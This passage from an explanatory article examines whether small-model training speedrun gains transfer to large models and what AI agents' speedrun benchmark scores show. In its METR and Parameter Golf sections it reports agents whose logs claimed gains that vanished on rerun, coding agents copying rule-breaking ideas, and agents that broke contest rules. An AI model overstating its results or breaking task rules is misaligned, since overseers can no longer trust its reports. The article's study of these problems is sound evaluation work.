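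The form of the table seems to matter too. Two of the changes that hurt Engram most were removing the gate *α* and no longer merging similar tokens. A simpler method, which averages n-gram vectors into the input embedding, gained much less from tables of the same size. A plain hashed embedding copied from a speedrun could therefore help a large model less than expected, even if the general idea transfers. MaxText, an open-source library for training large models, now includes an Engram layer, so developers can try the full design without writing it themselves.

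### Impossible scores in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from March to the end of April 2026, shows how scoring rules alone can produce a gain. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model on FineWeb, and the weights and training code together had to fit within 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte on validation text, and the baseline scored 1.2244. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries. The best valid entry scored 1.0565.

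Some entries reported far lower scores by adding n-gram caches, which are tables of counts that the program fills in while it processes the validation text. On 27 March, one entry claimed a score of 0.0881 bits per byte and another claimed 0.00000035. At the second score, the validation text of about 150 million bytes would compress to about 52 bits, which is less than seven bytes.

The scoring program looked only at the probability given to the correct token and did not check that the probabilities of all possible tokens added up to 1. A formula that returns 0.95 for every token does not predict anything, yet its loss is only 0.074 bits per token. At the baseline's 2.4 bytes per token, its score is 0.03 bits per byte. With 1,024 possible tokens, its probabilities add up to about 973. Dividing by that total gives each token a probability of 1/1,024, and the score rises to 4.2.

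A hashed cache can make this mistake by accident. It estimates a probability by dividing the count for a context and token together by the count for the context alone. Because different phrases share rows, the first count is often too high. If the table had only one row, both counts would be the same and every token would get a probability of 1. Idan3011 (2026) submitted a cache that scored 0.3922, with a model that scored 1.1478 on its own. Another contestant reran it with correct normalization and got 1.5134, so the cache had made the predictions worse than the model's own.

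Other programs went through the validation text twice. On the first pass, they built a table from the whole text. On the second, they rescored the same tokens using the table, which already included them.

The organizers disallowed hashed caches because they did not normalize correctly and used the target token to decide how to mix the predictions. Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, describes losing a score of 0.9642 to this ruling on the day he published an article about it. Through discussion on the contest's site, the community settled on four conditions:

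- A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens.
- The probabilities must add up to 1.
- A program may learn from validation text only after scoring it.
- It may score each token only once.

Similar but less obvious errors kept appearing. PPM-D, a compression method that predates neural language models, predicts one byte at a time, so contestants had to split the model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. Some gave each byte of an *n*-byte token the probability *p*^(1/*n*). If four equally likely two-byte tokens begin with different letters, the correct probabilities are 0.25 for the first byte and 1 for the second. This formula gives 0.5 for each, so the probabilities of the four possible first bytes add up to 2 instead of 1. Averaging with a PPM-D model that has the correct values gives the whole token a probability of 0.375 × 0.75, or about 0.28. The mixture appears to beat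 0.25, although neither model has information the other lacks. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* reports that PPM-D gives no gain when contestants do the conversion properly.

Maio's next method, SLOT, froze the model and fitted a small set of extra parameters to each stretch of validation text. It fitted 1,536 parameters to 96 tokens and then scored those same tokens, which lowered his result to 0.7406. The valid version, which fitted the parameters only to earlier tokens, scored 1.1775. He calls this a small improvement, but it is slightly worse than the 1.1602 his model scored without SLOT.

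Paudel and Sheshappanavar reach a more favourable conclusion about n-grams. Among 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those with n-gram backoff, which falls back on shorter contexts when a long one is missing, averaged 0.080 lower than the rest, by far the largest difference for any technique. But this puts their average below 1.02, well under the best score that OpenAI verified, so most of the advantage must come from unverified entries. The analysis excluded scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but that cutoff would still keep an invalid entry at 0.95. The winning recipe did keep a counter that used only earlier tokens. An early version of that method, with three counters, improved the score by about 0.003, but in at least one entry two of those counters used the token they were supposed to predict.

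This suggests that n-gram counts add little after ten minutes of training, which is about ninety times as long as the 6.7-second speedrun. The comparison is loose because the contest's 16-megabyte limit left no room for a large table of counts from the training text, so contestants had to collect counts from the validation text as they went.

The size limit also changed the value of learned tables. BigramHash, a version of the speedrun's hashed embeddings, appeared in 635 entries, but every row took bytes from the network. Maio had to cut his table from 2,048 rows to 1,024 to fit. The baseline's vocabulary allows about a million token pairs, so roughly a thousand pairs would share each row. BigramHash was not among the few techniques that kept a significant advantage among the stronger entries. That result is weak evidence about large tables, which the speedrun permits and Engram depends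 on.

Even valid gains could come from how models were scored. The baseline was tested on separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so tokens near the start of a block had almost no context. Sliding the block forward 64 tokens at a time gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context and improved the score by 0.032, with no change to the model. This method took 16 times as much computation, which the contest did not count. A model generating text in normal use already has the earlier tokens available, so this gain does not transfer to large models.

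Small false gains can be harder to catch than implausibly large ones. On the contest's last day, several entries scored between 1.043 and 1.047, only about 0.01 better than the leader. A widely copied data script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into the training data. Most of the contestants had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. OpenAI also saw coding agents copy rule-breaking ideas from high-scoring entries and develop them further.

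### Code written for one machine

Much of the engineering in the speedrun is specific to one type of GPU. Contestants use FlashAttention 3, an attention routine written for the H100's generation of chips, and write their own kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. A fused kernel combines several operations so the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. The best way to divide the work depends on the chip's memory and the size of the matrices, so a kernel tuned for matrices 768 wide on an H100 may be slow on a newer chip, or at Kimi K2's width of 7,168.

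The reason a kernel saves time often applies beyond the hardware it was written for. Muon repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, and the result is symmetric, so a kernel can compute half of it and copy the rest. This works for any matrix on any chip, although someone has to rewrite the code. Low-precision arithmetic also carries over. In nanochat, 8-bit training makes each step slightly worse but speeds it up enough for a net gain, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic. Developers still have to work out which layers can tolerate it for each model.

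Training speed depends on the individual machine as well as the type of chip. Maio ran the same code on nominally identical GPUs rented in several countries, and a step took 91 milliseconds in India and 216 in Japan. In a ten-minute contest, the faster machine would process 2.4 times as much text. Another machine started at 94 milliseconds per step and slowed to 122. djdumpling's speedrun record beat the previous one by less than 1 percent, and a difference that small is meaningful only if both scripts run on the same machine under the same conditions.

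### Schedules built around a stopping point

A speedrun script also plans its training schedule around when the run ends. The winning Parameter Golf recipe trained an ordinary 11-layer network for the first 35 percent of the time, then ran three of the layers three times each, which gave the network 17 layers' worth of processing without adding weights to store. Delaying the repetition allowed more training steps, because repeating layers makes each step slower. The recipe also lengthened the training texts from 1,024 to 2,048 and then 3,072 tokens, and lowered the learning rate so that it reached its minimum just as time ran out. If training stopped halfway, the learning rate would still be high and the model would not have trained on the longer texts.

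The speedrun similarly starts with short attention windows and widens them during training. This saves arithmetic while the model is still learning which words tend to appear near each other. Suppose a script widens the windows at steps 500 and 1,000 of a 1,500-step run. Copying those step numbers into Kimi K2's run of about 230,000 steps would keep the windows short for less than half a percent of training and save almost nothing. Stretching the schedule to the same fractions would keep the saving, but the model would then be unable to attend to distant text for two-thirds of a very long run. The speedrun lasts only about a minute, so its results can't show whether that does harm.

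Large-model developers also train on short texts before long ones, but with very different numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained their models on 262 billion tokens from shorter texts, then on another 30 billion from texts of 32,768 tokens each, so the long-text stage was about a tenth of the total. The order carries over from the speedrun, but a developer still has to find the right point to switch by testing at a larger scale.

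## What AI agents' scores on speedrun benchmarks measure

The NanoGPT speedrun is a convenient test for AI agents because a run takes minutes and produces a single number. Since 2025, several groups have used it to measure how well agents do AI research, with headline results ranging from less than 10 percent to more than 80 percent of human progress. Models improved a great deal over that time, but the tests also differ in how much help and time the agent gets. Every score comes from the small run alone, so a high score shows that an agent can speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter model, but not whether its ideas would help a large one.

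### Rebuilding known records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns the first 21 NanoGPT records into 19 tasks. It leaves out one record that only upgraded PyTorch. In each task, the agent starts with one record's training script and tries to match the speed of the next record. The agent gets either no hints or up to three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a plain-language description of it, and a short mock paper about it.

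The score for a task is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

The first record to use Muon cut training from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An agent that started from the 31.4-minute script and reached 28.8 minutes would score 0.40, because it saved 2.6 of those 6.5 minutes. The benchmark averages this fraction over all the tasks, so a record that cut training time by one percent counts as much as the Muon record.

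The researchers tested four models from early 2025, each with five search methods. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speedup on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent. Its best result, with all three hints, was 46 percent, so it missed more than half of the speedup even when told what to change. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted the harder change and broke the code. For the FlexAttention record, adding an explanation of the new tool with examples lowered o3-mini's score from 0.10 to 0.06.

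Agents did worst when they had to build on their own work. Given every hint, o3-mini recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup. Building on its own work, it then recovered only about 20 percent of the second speedup and none of the third. When it started from the human script instead, it recovered 60 percent of the second.

Newer models have far exceeded these scores. The benchmark's design still matters for interpreting later results, because a score obtained with hints measures whether an agent can implement a change already known to work. This skill doesn't involve judging which changes are worth trying, and Zhao, Magka and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for a research agent.

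### Progress per dollar

NanoGPT-Bench, from the AI research company Intology, gives agents no hints. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents get about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access and recover less than 10 percent of the progress people made in five months. That percentage is hard to interpret because the agents had far less time than the people did.

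In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents with human researchers in terms of money. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. This assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

Estimating the horizon requires knowing how much human labor a given speedup takes. Two prolific contestants told METR that six of their records had taken about 142 hours altogether. Those records sped up training by 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours of work per 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. For the same six records, the model's total was 37 percent below the contestants' figure, so METR scaled the model's estimates up. METR settled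 on 16 hours per 1 percent, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

This figure is probably too low, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the contestants spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, those hours come to about 28 per record, more than the 24 hours the two contestants reported for an average record.

METR then had six models try to improve the speedrun's 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model had five days, four machines with eight H100s apiece, and roughly $10,000 for model fees and GPU time combined. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively.

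At $2,500 per percentage point, human contestants would gain about 1.3 percent for $3,300. Opus 4.8 had therefore gained about 1.3 percent by the time it had spent that much. The remaining $6,700 or so added only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while people with the full $10,000 would have gained about 4 percent.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their logs showed progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran each supposed improvement more than 40 times. The models had kept the luckiest of many noisy results. Anyone who trusted the logs would have credited the models with discoveries, and might have spent far more money testing those discoveries on larger models.

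The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The order of the two models changes in the first row. In the last row, Opus 4.8's horizon is more than its run cost because the horizon there is the final speedup multiplied by the price of human work. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. METR expects a more economical setup to lower the cost without raising the final speedup much.

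METR's study also had the speedrun's maintainer review the changes made by the two best models, which provides some evidence about transfer. He would have accepted roughly 70 percent of the ideas, and these accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which the model arrived at by examining how long each step took.

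He rejected a change that froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The change saved 0.5 percent, but it works only when training stops at a known target loss, and a production run has no such target. He described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and "less useful for helping out on other models". This is one expert's opinion, but it suggests that even the accepted part of the speedup would shrink on a larger model.

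### Two weeks with other people's ideas

Prime Intellect gave agents much larger budgets on the optimizer track, where only the number of training steps counts. In its May 2026 experiment, Codex (GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.7) worked for two weeks and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. They could read other contestants' entries. *experiments autonomous speedrunning* reports that the reference version of Muon needed 3,500 steps and the best public entry at the start needed 3,225. Claude reduced this to 2,930 and Codex to 2,950, both better than the best human entry at the time.

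Much of that improvement began with people. The winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had just published, and on a minimum update size, also taken from a human entry. Claude found Contra-Muon when it looked at the public entries again, which it did only because it had stopped working and needed a restart. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, but sometimes to correct an agent that had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

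In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they needed new human entries to keep making progress.

The agents also discarded ideas too quickly. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tested a new optimizer, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down. In the first round they gave up on SOAP and Shampoo this way, but both agents' final recipes included SOAP. The early rejection could have misled anyone hoping to use the results at scale, since NVIDIA found that an improved SOAP slightly outperformed Muon in an 8-billion-parameter model.

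### How Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 percent of the gap

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. It made 153 runs, each on eight H200 GPUs. The agents received a well-tuned Muon script and knew that a better method existed, but they had to find it themselves.

The contest's organizers had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps. Under Prime Intellect's stricter rule it needed 3,290, so that is where the agents started. The best human result was a claim of 2,600 steps, in an entry still waiting for acceptance. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, so the share of the gap it closed was

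(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7 percent

Fable 5 made training 1.21 times faster by step count, and the human entry made it 1.27 times faster. If the human entry also needed 40 extra steps to pass the stricter rule, Fable 5's share of the human entry's reduction in steps would rise to 564/650, or 87 percent.

The table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with each model's best run.

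| Model | Steps | Gap closed | Steps after 24 hours | Length of run, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 3,160 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 3,205 | 1.1 |
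| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 used about 1,700 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of what the two agents had used in May. It beat their best result by more than 200 steps without reading anyone's entries. It started from a better-tuned script, but the result is still strong evidence that models became much better at this task within a few months.

Small differences in the table mean little. Two runs of the same model with the same software finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is 8 percent of the gap, so Opus 5's ten-step lead over Kimi K3 is well within this variation between runs. The runs also lasted different lengths of time, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three per model and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5 made half its progress on the first day and the rest over roughly the next week, so a shorter test would have underrated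 it. By comparison, OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the speedrun used a single H100 for less than a day.

GPT-5.5's results show how much an agent's score can depend on other people's ideas. It got down to 2,950 steps in May with access to the public entries, but only to 3,234 in August without it. The May run also had far more time and some human help, so access doesn't explain the whole difference.

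### Telling a gain from noise

To claim a record in the August experiment, an agent had to run a command that trained its recipe eight times, with seeds it could not change. A separate program accepted the claim if the average loss was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the contest's target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0013. If an agent submitted 50 recipes, each with a true average loss of exactly 3.28, it would have a 5 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

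The rule therefore protects fairly well against the problem that made two of METR's models falsely appear to improve. But every claim uses the same eight seeds, so an agent that submits many variants could end up with a recipe that suits those seeds particularly well.

Eight training runs per idea would waste compute, so the agents needed a way to screen ideas with less. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs were more common near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPUs do not always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

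Using the same seed for both recipes makes it possible to compare them with fewer runs. Suppose the standard deviation of the loss is 0.0013 between seeds and 0.0004 between repeats of one seed. If an agent runs two recipes once each with different seeds, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.0013 × √2, or about 0.0018, which would hide a real improvement of 0.001. With the same seed, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0006, and the improvement becomes easier to detect. This helps only to the extent that the seed affects both recipes equally, so a promising result still needs checking with other seeds.

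The stronger agents also revisited earlier decisions. After adding a component, they removed the others one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its previous record after a new normalization made them unnecessary. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a momentum setting it had already examined under an older recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer improve any single setting, it tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Weaker agents often rejected an idea after one seed or a crash. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, which evens out the size of updates across the rows of a matrix, because of errors in its own code.

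These habits are valuable in research at any scale. They are probably the best reason to treat a high score as a sign of research ability, since a researcher who can distinguish a small gain from noise needs fewer large experiments. But Prime Intellect also found that nearly all the models discovered similar ideas, and that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The best recipes combined matrix-based optimizers, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and weight averaging near the end of training.

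### The records that contestants accepted

Agents have also contributed to the main track, where a human reviewer must accept the code. By April 2026, the official history credited four records to agents, each jointly with a human contributor.

| Record | Agent and developer | Main change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | Work shared differently between GPUs; a gate on skip connections | 1.3% |
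| 60th | Locus, from Intology | One GPU program for capping the output scores and computing the loss | 0.9% |
| 69th | Aster, from Aster Lab | Better use of memory in GPU programs | 1.6% |
| 72nd | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training | not stated |

*Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports the gains in the first three rows, which together made training less than 4 percent faster. Locus's and Aster's changes only reduce the time a particular chip spends on the same calculation, so a large model would need its own version of the code. Station's changes affect learning, but they are settings for the early and late parts of a run that lasts about 90 seconds.

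Station also found that the compiled code had for months been ignoring the script's setting for attention window size, which no contestant had noticed. Finding such an error is a contribution even though it yields no new idea to transfer, and an agent that can do it would be useful to a company with a much larger training program.

METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate in depth and classed their ideas as borrowed or adapted. It cautions that four randomly chosen human records from the same period might look similar. The developers also did not disclose how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used, or how much people directed them.

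Aster needed only eight attempts to find its improvement, while many other systems need hundreds or thousands. Bicker argues that this makes Aster practical for tasks where each experiment takes hours. For example, Aster trained models to predict activity in a zebrafish brain, with runs of up to three hours, and matched the best human-designed model after 34 attempts. An agent that needs so few experiments could test its ideas directly on larger language models, although the speedrun record did not involve such a test.

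### From a high score to research ability

An agent may do well on the speedrun because it remembers improvements that contestants already found. METR started some runs from the 12th record, set in November 2024, but later decided not to use those runs as evidence. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, beginning with value embeddings, which contestants had added shortly after that record. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a source, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records.

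Starting from the latest record avoids this direct form of contamination. When METR asked the models about main-track records after the 78th, none could identify any. Removing internet access is less effective, because models have already been trained on much of the research literature. The models in Prime Intellect's August experiment had different training cutoffs, so their ranking may partly reflect which papers were in each model's training data.

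Contamination matters less to a company that only wants faster training. If an agent finds the right combination of published methods for a new model, the company saves compute no matter who invented them. But the agent's score then provides no new evidence about whether speedrun discoveries transfer, because other people had already discovered the methods.

A single score also does not show how much of a result came from invention. METR estimates that human contestants needed about 2 hours for each 1 percent gained from a borrowed idea and roughly eight times as long for each 1 percent gained from an invention. METR's expenditure horizon, like the other scores, counts a 1 percent gain from tuning the same as a 1 percent gain from a new method.

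Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of new ideas and could not tell whether it came from the models or from the task. The task may well discourage invention, because combining the dozens of published Muon variants gives small, reliable gains, while a new optimizer usually looks worse than a tuned one until it is tuned too. General search skill seems to help a lot on this task. *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes a pipeline that had improved a 32-year-old bound in combinatorics and was then applied to the optimizer track, using one or two machines with older GPUs.

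None of these scores includes a test on a larger model. Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that methods developed in such a speedrun would work at larger scale, or that anyone would use them to train real models. It values the contest as a test of research skill because feedback comes quickly.

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They want benchmarks on which a better score is itself a scientific advance, and they propose the speedrun as one, arguing that its discoveries "often generalize to language modeling as a whole". They mention optimizers, changes to number formats and new architectures as examples of training innovations that spread beyond their first task.

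Jin and colleagues' own result is a poor example of this. They had o3 write and revise about 900 versions of the speedrun script, and the best one cut the time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds. The main change was to store the weight matrices that Muon updates as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. They did not report testing this change on a larger model, and it may not transfer. The 16-bit format has only about eight binary digits of precision, so a weight stays the same if an update would change it by less than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Updates become smaller as the learning rate falls, and in a long run many of them could be lost to rounding. A run of under three minutes may finish before this does much harm.

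METR takes a position between the two. It expects small-scale tricks to fail at larger sizes but suggests that ideas whose benefits grow with scale could transfer, and it gives Muon as an example. That condition seems too strict, because even in the most favourable controlled comparison, Muon's speedup stayed constant across model sizes.

Some parts of the August recipes would probably transfer better than others. Limits on weight size resemble Hyperball, which did almost nothing for Muon on the optimizer track but increased its advantage at 1.2 billion parameters. A schedule that keeps the learning rate high until near the end depends more on the length of the run. Because the track counts only steps, some of the saving may come from optimizers that do more computation per step.

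An agent's rejections, like its discoveries, may hold only for small runs. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration, using a small simulation that took no GPU time. In exact arithmetic, its new coefficients brought nearly all singular values to within 0.1 percent of 1, while the standard ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. But the loss in the actual training run was 0.002 higher, so the agent rejected the change. That was sensible in a contest, but the experiment can't settle whether precision matters more in long runs, as some argue. DeepSeek chose a more precise iteration for its 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

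### Training agents on speedrun results

Reinforcement learning could make such preferences permanent. In all the experiments above, the models' weights stayed fixed while the agents searched. Tian and Yang instead used reinforcement learning to update the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model described a change to the training script, a separate frontier model wrote the code, and the result of the speedrun determined the reward.

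Their method charges each proposal for the time it takes. If a proposal earns reward *r* in time *t*, the model learns from

*r* − *ρt*

where *ρ* is an estimate, based on past attempts, of how much reward a good proposal earns per second. Suppose *ρ* is 0.002. A proposal that earns 1.0 in 200 seconds is then worth 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and one that earns 1.1 in 300 seconds is worth 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning on *r* alone would favour the second proposal, while this method favours the first.

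With the same total time, the model trained in this way got 85.7 percent further below the target loss of 3.28 than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This figure compares margins below the target, not training speed. If the ordinary method had reached a loss of 3.270, an 85.7 percent larger margin would mean a loss of about 3.261. In the example Tian and Yang show, the trained model proposed a faster GPU program for Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

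The first of these changes saves time on a particular machine, and large-model developers already use the second. Tian and Yang's main experiments did not test the proposals on larger language models. Scoring by time could also penalize ideas whose benefits appear only in long runs, such as weight decay for Muon, which slowed learning at first in Moonshot's tests but led to a lower loss later.

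## Retraining agents' discoveries on larger runs

A few groups have tested agents' discoveries from small runs on larger ones. The results range from a clear speedup on a language model about five times the size to no measurable gain on a production model. In nearly all of these tests, the increase in size was much smaller than that from the speedrun to a frontier model, and several tests also changed the data or the task.

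### Autoresearch on nanochat

In March 2026, Karpathy let an AI agent tune nanochat using his autoresearch tool. According to AI Productivity, the agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, checks the result and starts again, completing about 12 experiments an hour. The agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in roughly two days, and about 20 of them lowered the validation loss. Karpathy then applied these to a 24-layer model. The time to match GPT-2 on nanochat's leaderboard fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) and Blockchain News' *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026) give the same figures, but both repeat Karpathy's post.

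The 24-layer model has nearly five times as many parameters as the 12-layer one. According to a contest guide hosted by Mintlify, a 12-layer run takes about five minutes on the eight-GPU machine, so the larger run took more than 20 times as much compute.

Some of the changes corrected oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) mentions that attention lacked a scaling factor and that the value embeddings had no regularization. Because nanochat normalizes its queries and keys, an attention head without a scaling factor may be unable to put most of its weight on a few tokens. An oversight like this affects every model that uses the same code, so it isn't surprising that the fix worked at both sizes. A developer whose code never had the problem would gain nothing from the fix.

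Karpathy reported that the improvements were additive. If all 20 had contributed equally, each would have made training about 0.6 percent faster, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a single run. The leaderboard result is therefore good evidence for the whole set of changes but weak evidence for any one of them.

For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun's repository, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Much of what the agent took from it was tuning, but the agent also added smear and backout, which *Auto-Research Arena* identifies as the two architectural changes from Karpathy's search. The tricks from the speedrun helped in a model 11 times the size of the speedrun's, but how much of the 1.09-fold speedup came from them is unknown.

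Some of the roughly 680 changes that the agent rejected in the first round might have helped the larger model. Nanochat's batch size of half a million tokens, for example, suited the 12-layer model Karpathy had chosen it for. In February 2026 he doubled it for a 26-layer model and cut the time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. An agent that tested only the 12-layer model would probably have rejected the larger batch. Karpathy then added a rule that sets the batch size according to the model's depth.

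A large gain at 12 layers doesn't guarantee any gain at 24. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the 12-layer nanochat under a fixed time limit. After 200 trials, its CORE score had risen 39 percent, from 0.162 to 0.224. One agent found that the short attention windows ran on a slow routine, so it switched every layer to full attention, which ran on a faster one. Later trials used the saved time to train on more tokens. In the official nanochat, short windows save computation, so the same change would probably slow training there.

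### The same program for longer, or the same ideas in a new search

*Auto-Research Arena* tested its agents' discoveries in two ways, with opposite results. The original searches had nine targets, such as minimizing parameters, training tokens or training time. Each search started from a reference program with 50 million parameters and used ten-minute runs. A candidate counted only if its validation loss stayed below 1.05 bits per byte.

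For the stricter test, the researchers trained six winning programs for 60 minutes without changing anything. The table gives each program's saving after 30 minutes, compared with what the reference needed to reach the same loss. The saving is in the quantity the search was meant to reduce.

| Target of the search | Search method | Saving at 30 minutes | Ahead of the reference until | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
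|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | | | | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Training tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Optimizer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | not stated | 0.9409 |
| Optimizer updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | not stated | 0.9365 |

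All six programs finished behind the reference. GEAR's program reached 0.9593 after 30 minutes and 1.0 billion tokens, while the reference needed nearly 48 minutes and 1.77 billion tokens to reach the same score. But the GEAR program's learning rate had already fallen to its minimum of 2 percent at about 27 minutes. The learning rate in AutoScientists' program for training time reached zero at about 24 minutes, so the model could learn nothing more, and its score was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes.

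The savings at 30 minutes are probably overstated for the same reason, since the searched programs' learning rates had already come down while the reference was only halfway through its run. The losses at 60 minutes are biased the other way, because the searched programs could have kept learning if their schedules had been stretched to the full hour. Neither comparison shows whether the architectural and optimizer changes in these programs still help in a longer run.

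The other test reused the ideas but not the programs. The researchers collected the discoveries from all the searches into a library and gave it to an agent in a new search, this time for the lowest loss after up to an hour of training. The best design lowered the loss on held-out text from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters. At equal FLOPs, its training loss was 2.544, against 2.617 for the reference. At equal data, the reference's loss was 2.675, but it had not finished its run at that point.

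The new search mattered a great deal, since none of the 56 valid candidates in its first round beat the reference. In the remaining five rounds 203 of 249 did, as the agent learned which ideas worked together in hour-long runs. The agent drew ideas from the library and used the longer runs to decide which to keep. Measuring how much the library contributed would require a second search of the same length without it. The reference also stayed fixed while the agent tried 305 alternatives, so some of the gain may come from ordinary tuning for a one-hour run.

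More than half of the improvement came at an early step, when the agent made several layers share one value-embedding table and redistributed the capacity of the feed-forward layers, bringing the loss down to 0.9192. Merging the tables frees a large fraction of a 50-million-parameter model for other uses, but it would free a comparatively small fraction of a very large one. The last step replaced each feed-forward layer with two independent ones of half the width and lowered the loss by only 0.001. Each candidate was run only once, so a difference that small could be chance.

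The increase in scale was also very small, since the model stayed the same size and trained for six times as long. The result is evidence that ideas from ten-minute runs can be useful in one-hour runs, but even the one-hour run used only about half the compute of a NanoGPT speedrun. At the reference program's 239 million FLOPs per token, the hour's 2.2 billion tokens take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

Some of the agents' discoveries resemble methods that developers of large models already use or study. For example, an agent optimizing for memory use during text generation made layers share keys and values. Another, optimizing for training FLOPs, added a table of token vectors, somewhat like Engram. Sharing keys and values would earn little in a contest that rewards only training speed. However, the agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were probably trained on much of the relevant research,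 so the resemblance is weak evidence that a small-scale search can find such ideas by itself.

### Settings that helped a small model and hurt a larger one

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* gives the clearest examples of reversal. When the agent moved to a larger image classifier, it changed its conclusions about label smoothing and drop-path as well as mixup. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct answer, and drop-path skips randomly chosen layers during training.

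| Setting | 5.8 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | 22 million parameters, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Adding it gained 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing | Removing it gained 0.13 points | Adding it gained 0.30 points |
| Drop-path | Removing it gained 0.46 points | Removing it lost 0.60 points |

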